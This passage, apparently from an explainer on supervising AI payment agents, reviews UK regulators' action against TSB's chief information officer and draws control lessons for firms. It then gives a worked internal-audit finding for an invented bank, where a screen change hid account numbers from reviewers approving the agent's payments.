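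The two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million. Without a discount for settling, the total would have been £69.5 million, according to the Bank of England.

The PRA then took action against the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca. Its *Final Notice* (2023) concerns his oversight of the supplier, a company in the same group as TSB. About two weeks before the migration, the supplier sent a letter saying it was confident it would be ready, although some tests were unfinished. The supplier also relied on assurances from its own suppliers, and most of those assurances came with caveats. Abarca told the board in a single paragraph that he was satisfied the supplier's confirmation could be relied upon. The board's papers did not include the letter. The PRA concluded that the assurances were partly statements of "good intention or expectations" rather than of fact, and that he should have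 investigated further.

This case had no ownership gap, because Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered the bank's technology and he was responsible for the supplier relationship. The PRA fined him £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. It acted under the conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure their area complies, not under the duty of responsibility. It did not find that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what steps were reasonable.

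### What carries over to AI agents

Lawyers quoted by Law360 expect the FCA to take enforcement action over AI failings. Meanwhile, a firm can compare itself with the findings in older cases, and several lessons from them apply directly. An agent that releases payments needs an automatic limit at the last point before the money leaves, just as Knight's router and Citigroup's London desk needed one for orders. Warnings need someone whose job is to act on them. A firm needs test results even when a supplier is confident in its model, and informally deciding to skip a test can do as much harm as running a bad one.

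Addleshaw Goddard similarly reads past cases as requiring managers to understand what an AI tool depends on, how their firm tested it and how well it performs. But the law firm argues that the cases are only a partial answer, because many AI tools can make decisions themselves.

That difference matters most for the question about design. Knight's old code did the same thing each time it ran, and the SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. An agent may be installed correctly and still take a harmful step that it did not take in testing. The firm therefore has to show that its controls would contain actions nobody predicted, which is harder than showing that a technician copied a file to eight servers. It is also less clear what a competent manager would have done with a new technology than with a systems migration in 2018.

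### A written finding for the invented bank

In March, a customer complained that payment P-31907, which Nolan approved in two seconds on 2 December, had gone to a stranger. Internal audit examined all 10,000 payments that the agent sent to new accounts that month. It found that a software release had changed the review screen for one day.

A random sample of 59 payments from all of December would probably have included about three of the affected ones, but because the failures were clustered, a sample from the middle of the month would have included none.

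The auditor considered more than the money lost when rating the severity. The FCA considers, among other things, how long a breach lasted, whether it reveals systemic weaknesses, and the risk of loss as well as the actual loss. An internal rating can sensibly use the same factors.

The auditor did not blame Nolan, because the screen showed no account number for her to check. The auditor also avoided giving "human error" as a cause, because that would have led to a reminder to staff, which would not have prevented the same problem in the next software release.

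| Part | Finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Version 3 of the bank's review policy requires a reviewer to approve the account and amount before the agent releases a payment to an account new to the customer. |
| Evidence | From 13:00 on 2 December to 13:00 on 3 December, the review screen displayed the agent's summary without the account number. Reviewers approved 500 payments in that time. The telephone log contains calls to customers about 40 of them. For the other 460, the only recorded reason is the form's default text, and audit could not establish whether reviewers checked the account elsewhere. Using the payment system's own list and other banks' confirmations, audit found that three payments, worth £16,700, went to the wrong accounts. The other 9,500 payments that month have complete records. |
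| Type of gap | Design, because reviewers could not check the account on the screen. Evidence, because the records do not show whether they checked it another way. Ownership, because nobody answered for the screen. |
| Cause | The technology team shortened the screen to speed up the queue and classified this as a change of layout, so risk staff did not test it. The screen had no entry in the inventory, and the payments and technology teams each believed the other was responsible for it. When a reviewer complained, the technology team restored the old screen, but nobody checked the payments that reviewers had already approved. |
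| Severity | High. The fault lasted one day and the known loss is small, but payments worth about £2 million left without a reliable check, ten times the £200,000 that Dallow had agreed to risk. Another release could cause the same fault. |
| Owner | Ruth Dallow |
| Remedy | By 31 March, refund the three customers and try to recover the money. By 15 April, make the payment system reject any approval unless the review system confirms that it displayed the account and amount. By 30 April, add the screen to the inventory with Tom Perrin as its daily owner, and require risk staff to test every change to it with planted errors. |
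| Closing the finding | In July, internal audit will check the approvals made on the first day after each change to the screen, as well as 59 chosen at random from the whole period since April. Dallow cannot close the finding herself. |
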